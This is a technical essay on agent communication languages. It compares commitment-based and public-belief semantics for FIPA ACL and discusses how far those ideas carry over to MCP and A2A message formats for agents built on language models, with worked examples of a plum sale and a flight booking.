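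A `request` is harder to define because an agent cannot commit another agent just by asking. Fornara and Colombetti therefore introduce the precommitment, which becomes a commitment only if the receiver accepts. The receiver can also reject the precommitment, let it time out, or fulfil it without a separate acceptance by doing what the sender asked.

A `propose` joins a conditional request to a conditional promise. The proposer j asks i to do p if j does q, and promises to do q if i accepts. Accepting turns i's precommitment into a commitment, so i can accept only if j has actually made an offer. FIPA's `accept-proposal` doesn't enforce this requirement.

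In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to give `inform` a richer meaning. The sender commits to the claims that the content is true, that it believes the content, and that it has good reason to know it. The claim about belief remains as hard to check as FIPA's precondition, and Singh accepts that nobody can rely on it between strangers. A receiver can challenge the other two claims. Singh's formula for `request` is less convincing because it commits the receiver at once, while Singh writes in the accompanying text only that the sender expects the receiver to commit.

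These definitions change who is at fault. The seller that honestly quoted 5 for plums that cost 8 complied with FIPA's `inform`, but it would have violated a commitment that the price is 5. Sartre's prisoner Pablo, who meant to lie about the cemetery but turned out to be right, would have kept his commitment. This suits trade, where a buyer that relied on a wrong price may not care much why it was wrong. It is harsh on a weather service, which would violate a commitment every time it predicted rain for a day that stayed dry, so the service would do better to commit to a probability.

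Fornara and Colombetti define a promise the same way as an `inform` about the sender's own future action. In their system, every `inform` creates an obligation, so an agent that merely predicts what it will do has promised to do it. FIPA's `agree` has a similar form but creates no obligation.

The 2002 definitions leave out declarations, such as an auctioneer's "sold". *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (Colombetti, 2004) extends the set to all five of Searle's classes of speech acts. Verdicchio and Colombetti also built a library of acts based on commitments.

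### One sale, message by message

On 1 June, seller j offers buyer i 50 boxes of plums for 250 euros, with delivery by 10 June and payment by 20 June. Under Fornara and Colombetti's definitions, the sale involves two commitments:

| Event | j's commitment to deliver | i's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June: j sends `propose` | Conditional on i's acceptance | Precommitment |
| 2 June: i accepts | Active | Conditional on delivery |
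| 9 June: the plums arrive | Fulfilled | Active |
| 18 June: i pays | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

The sale can also end in other ways:

| Event | j's commitment to deliver | i's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|
| i rejects the offer | Lapsed | Cancelled |
| 10 June passes without a delivery | Violated | Lapsed |
| The plums arrive, but 20 June passes without payment | Fulfilled | Violated |

Acceptance therefore binds the buyer as well as the seller, whereas FIPA's formulas leave out any intention to pay.

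An outsider can detect a breach without knowing what either agent believes. It reads the `propose` and the acceptance, works out the two commitments and waits for the deadlines. If the plums have not arrived by the end of 10 June, j has violated its commitment, whether it never meant to deliver or its van broke down. A `failure` message would explain the breach but not undo it, since only i can release j from the commitment. Singh, however, allows a debtor to cancel under rules that may impose a substitute commitment, such as a refund.

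The outsider still needs reliable information about the delivery, which a log of messages cannot supply. Fornara and Colombetti use a "notifier" to mark each statement as true or false, but they do not explain how it finds out. Suppose j informs i that the plums have arrived, and i informs j that they have not. One of them has violated the commitment created by its `inform`, but the outsider needs something like a carrier's receipt to tell which. This is still an improvement on FIPA's definitions, because a delivery can leave evidence outside the agents, while a belief may not.

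In *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols*, Flores and Kremer let the agents settle the question themselves. A commitment stays on both agents' records until one proposes to discharge it and the other accepts. After delivering the plums, j would propose to discharge its commitment, and i would accept, reject or make a counterproposal. The record is unambiguous when the two agree, but a dishonest buyer could refuse to acknowledge the delivery, and the agents would then need an arbitrator.

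Commitments also make conversations more flexible. Before accepting, i may want to ask how large the boxes are. In a FIPA protocol, i would have to open a separate conversation to ask this. Singh points out that agents can insert such digressions freely as long as the commitments stay unchanged. If j has already promised to deliver, the agents can also skip the request and agreement and start from that promise.

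A designer can also use commitments to check a protocol. Fornara and Colombetti require every commitment to be fulfilled, violated or empty by the time a conversation ends. FIPA's propose protocol would fail this test, because it ends when the proposal is accepted, while the proposer still has to act. Their *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* develops the approach further.

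### Keeping FIPA's acts but making their meaning public

Some researchers wanted to keep FIPA's acts and logic but make the meanings public. In *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* (2006), Gaudou, Herzig, Longin and Nickles accept that outsiders generally cannot determine an agent's beliefs, but think commitments are not formalised or understood well enough. They propose a semantics based on what agents have publicly expressed.

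A companion paper by Gaudou and colleagues spells out the definitions. Its central operator, G, means that something is publicly established in a group. For a conversation between i and j alone, and with B for belief, their `inform` becomes:

```
Precondition:  ¬G Bᵢφ ∧ ¬G ¬Bᵢφ ∧ ¬G Bⱼφ ∧ ¬G ¬Bⱼφ
Effect:        G Bᵢφ ∧ G Iᵢ Bⱼφ ∧ G Bᵢ¬Bⱼφ
```

The precondition of `inform` is that neither agent has publicly expressed whether it believes φ. Afterwards it is established that i believes φ, that i intends j to believe it, and that i thinks j does not yet believe it. "Established" means only that i has expressed these attitudes and can no longer deny having done so. An `inform` therefore takes place even if j knows that i is lying, which FIPA's formulas rule out.

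The table compares four definitions of `inform`, for a sender i that tells j it is raining.

| Definition | What must hold beforehand | What the message brings about |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA | i believes it is raining and does not believe that j has a view | Nothing certain; i intends j to believe it |
| Fornara and Colombetti | Nothing about beliefs | i is committed to j that it is raining |
| Singh | Nothing about beliefs | i is committed to the rain, to its own sincerity and to having good reason |
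| Gaudou and colleagues | Neither agent has taken a public position on the rain | It is established that i believes it is raining and intends j to believe it |

An observer who has seen the whole conversation can check the conditions in the last row, but they are strict. Once the buyer has publicly agreed to a price of 5, the seller may not inform it that the price is 5. Corrections are also difficult. A seller that has said the price is 8 has publicly ruled out 5, so it may not announce a reduction to 5 unless the messages specify when each price applies. Gaudou and colleagues leave belief revision to later work. Their published formula for `refuse` also needs correcting, because it establishes that the refusing agent intends to perform the action, which is the effect `agree` should have.

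The operator applies to a particular group, so agents can establish contradictory things in different groups. In the paper's example, agent 0 privately tells agent 1 that agent 2 is not smart, then tells agents 1 and 2 that agent 2 is smart. Similarly, a seller could privately quote 5 to one buyer and 8 to another without contradicting itself in either conversation, though Singh's rule about equal quotes would forbid this.

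Boella and colleagues reach a similar result with roles. They attribute public beliefs and goals to the role an agent plays in a dialogue, and leave out the agent's private beliefs. A seller in two negotiations has a separate set of public beliefs in each. It may tell the two buyers incompatible stories, but it should not contradict itself when talking to the same buyer. The approach lets developers reuse logics and programs written for FIPA's semantics.

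Koo, in *Study on the Illocutionary Effect-Based FIPA-ACL Semantics*, also redefines `inform` and `request` in public terms, using the common ground between the agents.

If j agrees to deliver the plums, Gaudou and colleagues' logic records that j has publicly expressed an intention to deliver, but not that j is obliged to. They say explicitly that they do not try to determine whether an agent must act. A designer who wants to hold j to the delivery has to add a rule that turns the expressed intention into an obligation.

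### What commitments leave out

The best argument for keeping mental states is that they help an agent decide what to say. With FIPA's rational effects, an agent can plan a message by looking for an act with the effect it wants. Under Fornara and Colombetti's definitions, the effect of an `inform` is a commitment by the sender, which the sender rarely wants for its own sake. To plan the message, the agent also needs a theory of why the receiver would believe a sender that has made this commitment.

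Gaudou and colleagues argue that a public layer of commitments does not always remove the need to refer to private mental states, especially when agents deliberate. *Logical formalization of social commitments* (2009) adds that commitments have no clear definition and are unrelated to the agents' reasoning. It tries to solve both problems by combining a logic of belief, desire and intention with the logic of what is publicly established.

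Defenders of commitments can answer that a language does not have to explain why its speakers say what they do. Singh lets designers use beliefs and intentions inside their own agents, provided that the agents' public behaviour complies with the standard. This division of labour is sensible because a seller's program can use FIPA's definitions to choose its next message, while its customers rely on commitments to judge the message afterwards.

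Unlike FIPA's formulas, commitments also need a mechanism to keep agents in agreement about what each of them owes. This is difficult when messages cross. Suppose j withdraws its offer just as i accepts it. i may conclude from the messages it has seen that j must deliver, while j concludes that it need not. The designer has to decide which message takes precedence, or have a trusted third agent keep the record.

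Somebody must also act on violations. Flores and Kremer leave compliance to research on norms, trust, sanctions and reputation. If a seller can take the money, fail to deliver and return the next day under a new name, even a perfect record of the violation does little to help the buyer.

### Where the debate went

By the end of the 2000s, researchers on agent communication had largely moved away from defining messages by agents' mental states. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) collects position statements from nine of these researchers, along with their replies to one another. The nine agreed that communication in open systems needs a social semantics, that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for specifying protocols there, and that commitments are an important part of the alternative. The group was not neutral, since it included Singh, Fornara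 and Colombetti, and none of the nine had designed FIPA's semantics.

Jones and Artikis recall in the paper that in about 2001 FIPA itself called for alternative approaches that relied on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Jones and Colombetti responded, and some leading members of FIPA were enthusiastic. But FIPA did not follow up, and it kept its mentalistic definitions in the standard.

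The nine researchers disagreed about how much commitments can explain. Jones and Artikis doubt that an assertion is a commitment. When someone says that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes, "ought" expresses a normal expectation, not an obligation. They think an assertion ought to be true in the same sense, as a reliable sign of how things are. Singh replies that there are two kinds of commitment, practical ones to act and dialectical ones to stand by a claim. This answers part of the objection, but a designer then has to handle failures of the two kinds differently. For example, a seller that does not deliver may owe a refund, while a forecaster that was wrong may owe only a correction.

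Dignum objects that commitments don't solve the problem, because their link to behaviour is as undefined as that of beliefs. Chopra answers that commitments are meant to set expectations that an agent must meet to comply, not to predict behaviour. Chopra is right about their purpose, but an agent deciding whether to pay in advance still needs to predict what the seller will do. Dignum also warns that flexible conversations require more computation, so a fixed protocol may be enough for a simple application.

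Singh went furthest and advised researchers to give up on a general-purpose language. A price quote may report the last trade on a stock market, make a firm offer in a shop, or state the bid to beat in an auction. No single definition of `inform` or `propose` covers all three, so Singh wants each community to define its own messages by the commitments they create, using a common procedure to add, narrow and broaden definitions. Traders in one market would then have precise terms, but two firms from different markets would again have to agree on meanings before their agents could talk, which is the problem FIPA set out to solve.

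Chopra and colleagues report that researchers had used commitments to model car insurance, foreign exchange and RosettaNet, a set of standards for business transactions. But developers still lacked software for running commitment-based agents. They suggest that JADE left out FIPA's semantics because mentalistic definitions are hard to implement. France Telecom's add-on shows that implementing them was possible, at least for most of the acts.

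Singh (2018) still described compliance as "impossible under mentalism" in the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*. That claim is too strong for an agent whose data a tester controls, but fair for a stranger's agent. Chopra (2025) recommends formally specified, asynchronous protocols, which address the problem of messages that cross in transit.

The two traditions can also share a message format. *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, a set of unsigned notes on the web, describes CBCL, a language that reuses FIPA's typed messages, with their fields for the conversation, ontology and protocol, but gives them a publicly verifiable meaning based on commitments. Developers who use FIPA's messages can do much the same without changing their parsers. They can choose their own protocol name, publish what each message in that protocol commits its sender to, and agree on who records the commitments.

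## Choosing a message format for agents built on language models

A designer building agents on language models in late 2026 will rarely start with FIPA ACL, because two newer protocols have the software and the users. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects a model to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Neither has communicative acts or a logic of belief, so the designer has to decide which parts of FIPA ACL are worth adding.

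### What MCP specifies

In MCP, a client (the program that runs the model) calls a server that offers tools. The client sends `tools/list` to get the list of tools. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the server describes a tool called `get_weather` in plain English. It also gives a JSON Schema listing the fields the tool expects, in this case a city name or zip code. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. This is close to the remote procedure calls that Labrou and Finin placed a level below agent languages, because the caller names the procedure to run.

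The current version of MCP, 2026-07-28, removed sessions from the protocol, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries all the protocol details the server needs, so any copy of the server can handle it. If a tool has to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished booking, it returns a label that the model passes back in the next call. If the tool needs more information from the user, it returns `input_required` with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. The next version is due on 30 March 2027 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

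### What A2A specifies

A2A has four main objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A message contains text, files or structured data. A task is a piece of work whose state changes over time, and an artifact is something the task produces, such as a ticket. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque, so a client sees the card and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plans. That agent may use MCP to do the work.

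Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on A2A tasks lists eight states besides "unspecified". An active task is submitted or working, a paused one is waiting for input or authorisation, and a finished one is completed, failed, canceled or rejected. An agent rejects a task if it "can't or won't proceed", whereas FIPA's formula for `refuse` covers only an agent that can't. A2A therefore suits an unwilling agent better, though the client has to read the accompanying text to learn whether the agent was unable or unwilling.

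Accounts of A2A's history differ. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the foundation that now hosts the protocol, Ghumare (2026) writes that Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and that the text of version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) puts the donation in 2026 and mentions a version 1.0.1 from May, while the specification lists 1.0.0 as its latest release. Developers can ignore the difference between 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 because agents negotiate only the first two numbers of the version, here 1.0.

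The specification also contradicts itself on when an agent must answer. One passage requires the operation for sending a message to return immediately, while another makes the client wait by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare says waiting is the actual default and warns that it causes long jobs to time out. A client that delegates a slow booking should set `returnImmediately` to true.

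### Item by item

| | FIPA ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit act | A performative in every message | None, but the method and tool name fix the operation | None; a message shows only which side sent it |
| Conversation control | Conversation and reply labels, deadlines, named protocols | Each request stands alone | `contextId` for the conversation, `taskId` for the job |
| Task states | Agents infer them from messages | An optional extension for long tasks | Nine, which the server records |
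| Discovery | A directory outside the language | `tools/list` | An agent card at a fixed address |
| Content language | Any, including SL | JSON that follows the tool's schema | Natural language, files or JSON |
| Formal meaning | A logic of belief and intention | None | None |

A2A handles clarifying questions and cancellation better than FIPA's protocols do. A courier that needs to know a box's weight before it agrees can pause the A2A task, ask its question and continue when the answer arrives with the same `taskId`, instead of opening a separate conversation. A client that cancels a task gets back either the updated task or an error if the task can no longer be canceled, so it does not have to guess which message an `inform` answers.

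FIPA ACL supports bargaining better than A2A does. A2A has no equivalent of `cfp`, `propose` or `accept-proposal`, and its messages have no standard field for a deadline. Two agents can negotiate in ordinary text, but a program monitoring the exchange cannot use the protocol to detect when they have reached a deal.

### One booking in both formats

Suppose a customer's assistant, i, wants a travel agent, j, to book a flight. In FIPA ACL, with an ontology invented for this example, the request looks like this:

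```
(request
  :sender          (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language        fipa-sl
  :ontology        air-travel
  :protocol        fipa-request
  :conversation-id i-77
  :reply-with      book1
  :reply-by        20261210T170000000Z
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name j)
        (book-flight SFO JFK (date 2026 12 18))))")
```

In A2A, the client can send the same request as a sentence:

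```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Book me a flight from San Francisco
               to New York on 18 December."
    }]
  }
}
```

The line break in the text is only for printing. The A2A message does not name the receiver, because the client sends it to the address on j's card. `ROLE_USER` means the message comes from the client, and it would be the same if i were asking a question or complaining about a delay.

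The FIPA message specifies JFK because the ontology has a place for an airport code. The developer of agent i had to learn that vocabulary first. The A2A message needs no shared vocabulary, but "New York" could mean JFK, LaGuardia or Newark, so j has to ask or guess. The rest of the booking could run as follows:

| What happens | FIPA ACL | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| j needs a detail from i | A separate conversation under `fipa-query` | The task pauses as "input required" |
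| j takes on the booking | `agree`, which is optional here | The task is "working" |
| j books the flight | `inform` that the action is done | The task is "completed", with the ticket as an artifact |
| j declines | `refuse` | The task is "rejected" |
| j tries but finds no seat | `failure` | The task is "failed" |
| i changes its mind | `cancel` | The cancel operation |

The ticket belongs in an artifact because A2A does not guarantee that a client will see every message. A client that loses its connection may miss some of them, and the agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. For the same reason, j should put the fare conditions in an artifact.

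### The claim that ACP inherited FIPA's acts

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) as having "typed performatives (propose, accept, reject, counter)" and a FIPA heritage. If this and similar descriptions were accurate, ACP would be the obvious choice for a designer who wants a modern protocol with explicit acts.

ACP's own examples do not support this. The example reply from a simple agent that repeats what it receives includes the sender's role, the content with its format, and the status of the run, but no speech act. An early description of the message body by BeeAI, the IBM project behind ACP, divides it into parts of type text, image or artifact. These types identify the format of the content, not what the sender is doing with it. ACP also has a different origin, since BeeAI built the first version on top of MCP.

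There is little reason to start a project with ACP. It merged into A2A in August 2025, and Besen and Gutowska report in *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?* that its team is winding down development.

### The case for plain language

Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, argue that the work of interpreting messages has moved twice. It was done in the agent platform in FIPA's generation, then in the data with the Semantic Web, a project to annotate the web with machine-readable meanings, and is now done in the language model. A model has learned from ordinary text what a flight is, so two firms no longer need to agree on an ontology before their agents can talk. Petrova and colleagues name the effort of reaching such agreements as one of the main reasons for the Semantic Web's limited adoption.

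The argument is even stronger for speech acts than for ontologies. A competent model can tell that "Book me a flight" is a request, so labeling it as one is redundant. If the label is wrong, the receiver has to choose between it and the text.

The evidence for this position comes mostly from adoption. MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, and using them doesn't require writing an ontology in SL. Petrova and colleagues also count publications. Work on FIPA ACL and agent communication languages peaked in 2003 at about 44 of every 100,000 computer science publications, while "agentic AI" reached 807 in the first five months of 2026. These figures measure downloads and publications, but not how often agents misunderstand one another.

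*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes FIPA's limited uptake to the complexity of managing ontologies and to verbose XML. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is weak because developers could choose one of FIPA's shorter formats.

### The case that meaning is still unsettled

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 protocols and finds that most handle transport and message structure well but offer little help with clarifying a request or checking that both sides understood it. If an agent receives "Book a flight to Springfield", the protocol does not settle which Springfield the sender means. Each team then solves the problem in its own prompts and wrapper code, which creates hidden problems when agents from different teams interact.

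Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, add that a clear request can still be incomplete. They propose one layer that gives every message an act such as `REQUEST`, `INFORM` or `PROPOSE`, and another that requires the agents to agree on a versioned schema before they start. One agent lists the schemas it supports, the other picks one, and software then checks the content of every message against it. If the travel schema requires an airport code and the request gives only "New York", the receiving agent sends a `QUERY` about that field. The schema agreement would be a real addition to FIPA, which had no procedure for agreeing on an ontology.

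Both papers misjudge what A2A provides. Fleming and colleagues illustrate the problem with an A2A-style message that contains a `performative` field, but A2A has no such field, so it standardises even less than they suggest. Yuan and colleagues write that current agents lack built-in mechanisms for clarification, although both A2A and MCP let an agent pause and ask for input. However, neither protocol requires an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a model can guess the wrong airport without violating either protocol.

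### An experiment with queries and schemas

Fleming and colleagues tested part of their proposal on two sets of requests. The first contains general knowledge questions from AmbigNQ, 1,172 with several readings and 830 without. The second contains flight bookings, 57 with an unresolved choice of airline and 273 without.

The study compared three methods. In "guess", the model answers at once. In "clarify", it may first ask a question in its own words. In the protocol version, it marks each field as settled, ambiguous or missing, and sends a `QUERY` for every field that is not settled. A script with access to the right answers replied to all questions. The table gives accuracy on ambiguous requests, with the average number of calls to the model in brackets.

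| Requests | Model | Guess | Clarify | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | Claude Sonnet | 35% (1.00) | 44% (1.10) | 52% (2.00) |
| General questions | Gemma | 25% (1.00) | 28% (1.31) | 38% (2.00) |
| Flight bookings | Claude Sonnet | 0% (1.00) | 67% (2.93) | 72% (1.00) |
| Flight bookings | Gemma | 16% (1.00) | 75% (3.00) | 88% (1.00) |

In the flight tests, asking in plain language achieved most of the gain but took about three calls to the model instead of one. Sonnet's advantage from the protocol, 72% against 67%, is about three bookings out of 57, and each test was run only once. On the general questions, the models seldom asked, and the protocol did better by requiring them to check.

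In another test with Sonnet, the researchers kept the exchange but removed the schema's list of possible values. Accuracy on ambiguous flight bookings stayed at 72%, because the model doesn't need a list of airlines to notice that a customer hasn't named one. On 300 of the general questions, accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, barely above guessing.

That drop probably overstates the value of a schema. With the list, the model averaged exactly two calls on ambiguous questions and one on the others, which suggests that the list revealed which questions were ambiguous. An agent in ordinary use would rarely have a list of every possible reading of a question.

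The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the acts, because every run of the protocol used the labels `QUERY` and `INFORM`. The results support checking requests for missing fields, which a designer can do in A2A or MCP without performatives. To test the labels, researchers would have to remove them, keep the schema and questions fixed, and compare errors and costs.

### Whose belief would a formula describe?

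Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or only produce text that resembles a believer's. A designer can apply FIPA's sincerity condition without settling this question, but needs to decide what `Bᵢφ` refers to.

A model's answers are a poor guide to its beliefs in FIPA's sense, because a model may answer yes to a question and no to a paraphrase of it, and FIPA's logic rules out such contradictions. The model's internal calculations are no easier to use, because there is no agreed way to read FIPA's beliefs from them, and in A2A the other party cannot see them.

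The surrounding program's records are more useful. As with the plum seller's price table, the designer can declare that travel agent j believes a flight is booked exactly when the airline's system has returned a confirmation number. Ordinary code can then block any message that reports a booking without a confirmation number. This makes it possible to check the sincerity condition for bookings, prices and payments, but not for statements that no record covers, such as "This hotel is quiet".

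Intentions also belong to the whole program rather than the model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the customer's instruction may drop out of that text before the booking is done. KQML's developers imagined a similarly forgetful agent in 1997. An A2A task can keep a record of the intention if the program always includes every open task in the model's input.

FIPA's conditions about the receiver's views are not worth enforcing. They would stop j from repeating a departure time that i already knows, even though repeating it is a good way to catch a mistake. Even the sincerity check helps only the firm that runs the agent, so published commitments serve the firm's customers better.

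### Adding a few acts to A2A

The strongest reason to add an explicit act to a message is that programs other than language models have to handle it. MCP's July release, for example, requires clients to put the method and the tool's name in the header of each web request, so that a gateway can route and authorise the request without reading its body. FIPA separated the outer message from the content for a similar reason. If A2A messages were labelled with their act, a gateway could pass questions about fares straight through but hold every acceptance above $500 until a person approves it.

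Only a few of FIPA ACL's acts are worth adding. A2A's task states already convey much of what `agree`, `refuse` and `failure` would, and a second label could contradict them. But A2A has no equivalent for proposals, acceptances and rejections, and misreading one can cost money. For example, "$300 on the 18th would be fine" could be a comment on a price or an instruction to buy.

A2A lets developers add fields through extensions. With an extension invented for this example, i could accept an offer from j like this:

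```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-5",
    "taskId": "task-31",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "extensions": ["urn:example:booking-acts:v1"],
    "metadata": {
      "urn:example:booking-acts:v1": {
        "act": "accept-proposal",
        "inReplyTo": "offer-2"
      }
    },
    "parts": [{
      "mediaType": "application/json",
      "data": {
        "from": "SFO", "to": "JFK", "date": "2026-12-18",
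        "price": 300, "currency": "USD"
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The document that defines the extension should list the required fields and state what an acceptance commits each side to. Agent j should mark the extension as required on its card. Otherwise, under A2A Protocol, agents should ignore the extension if they do not support it, so one side might treat the acceptance as ordinary text. If the developers later change a field's meaning, they have to give the extension a new identifier, a safeguard that FIPA's ontology names lacked.

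If j is only a set of tools that i's model calls through MCP, using one tool to quote a fare and another to buy a ticket makes the same distinction without an extension.

In either protocol, a model can still pick the wrong label or tool and buy a ticket when the customer only asked about the price. For purchases, the program should therefore set `accept-proposal` itself after the customer approves the offer.
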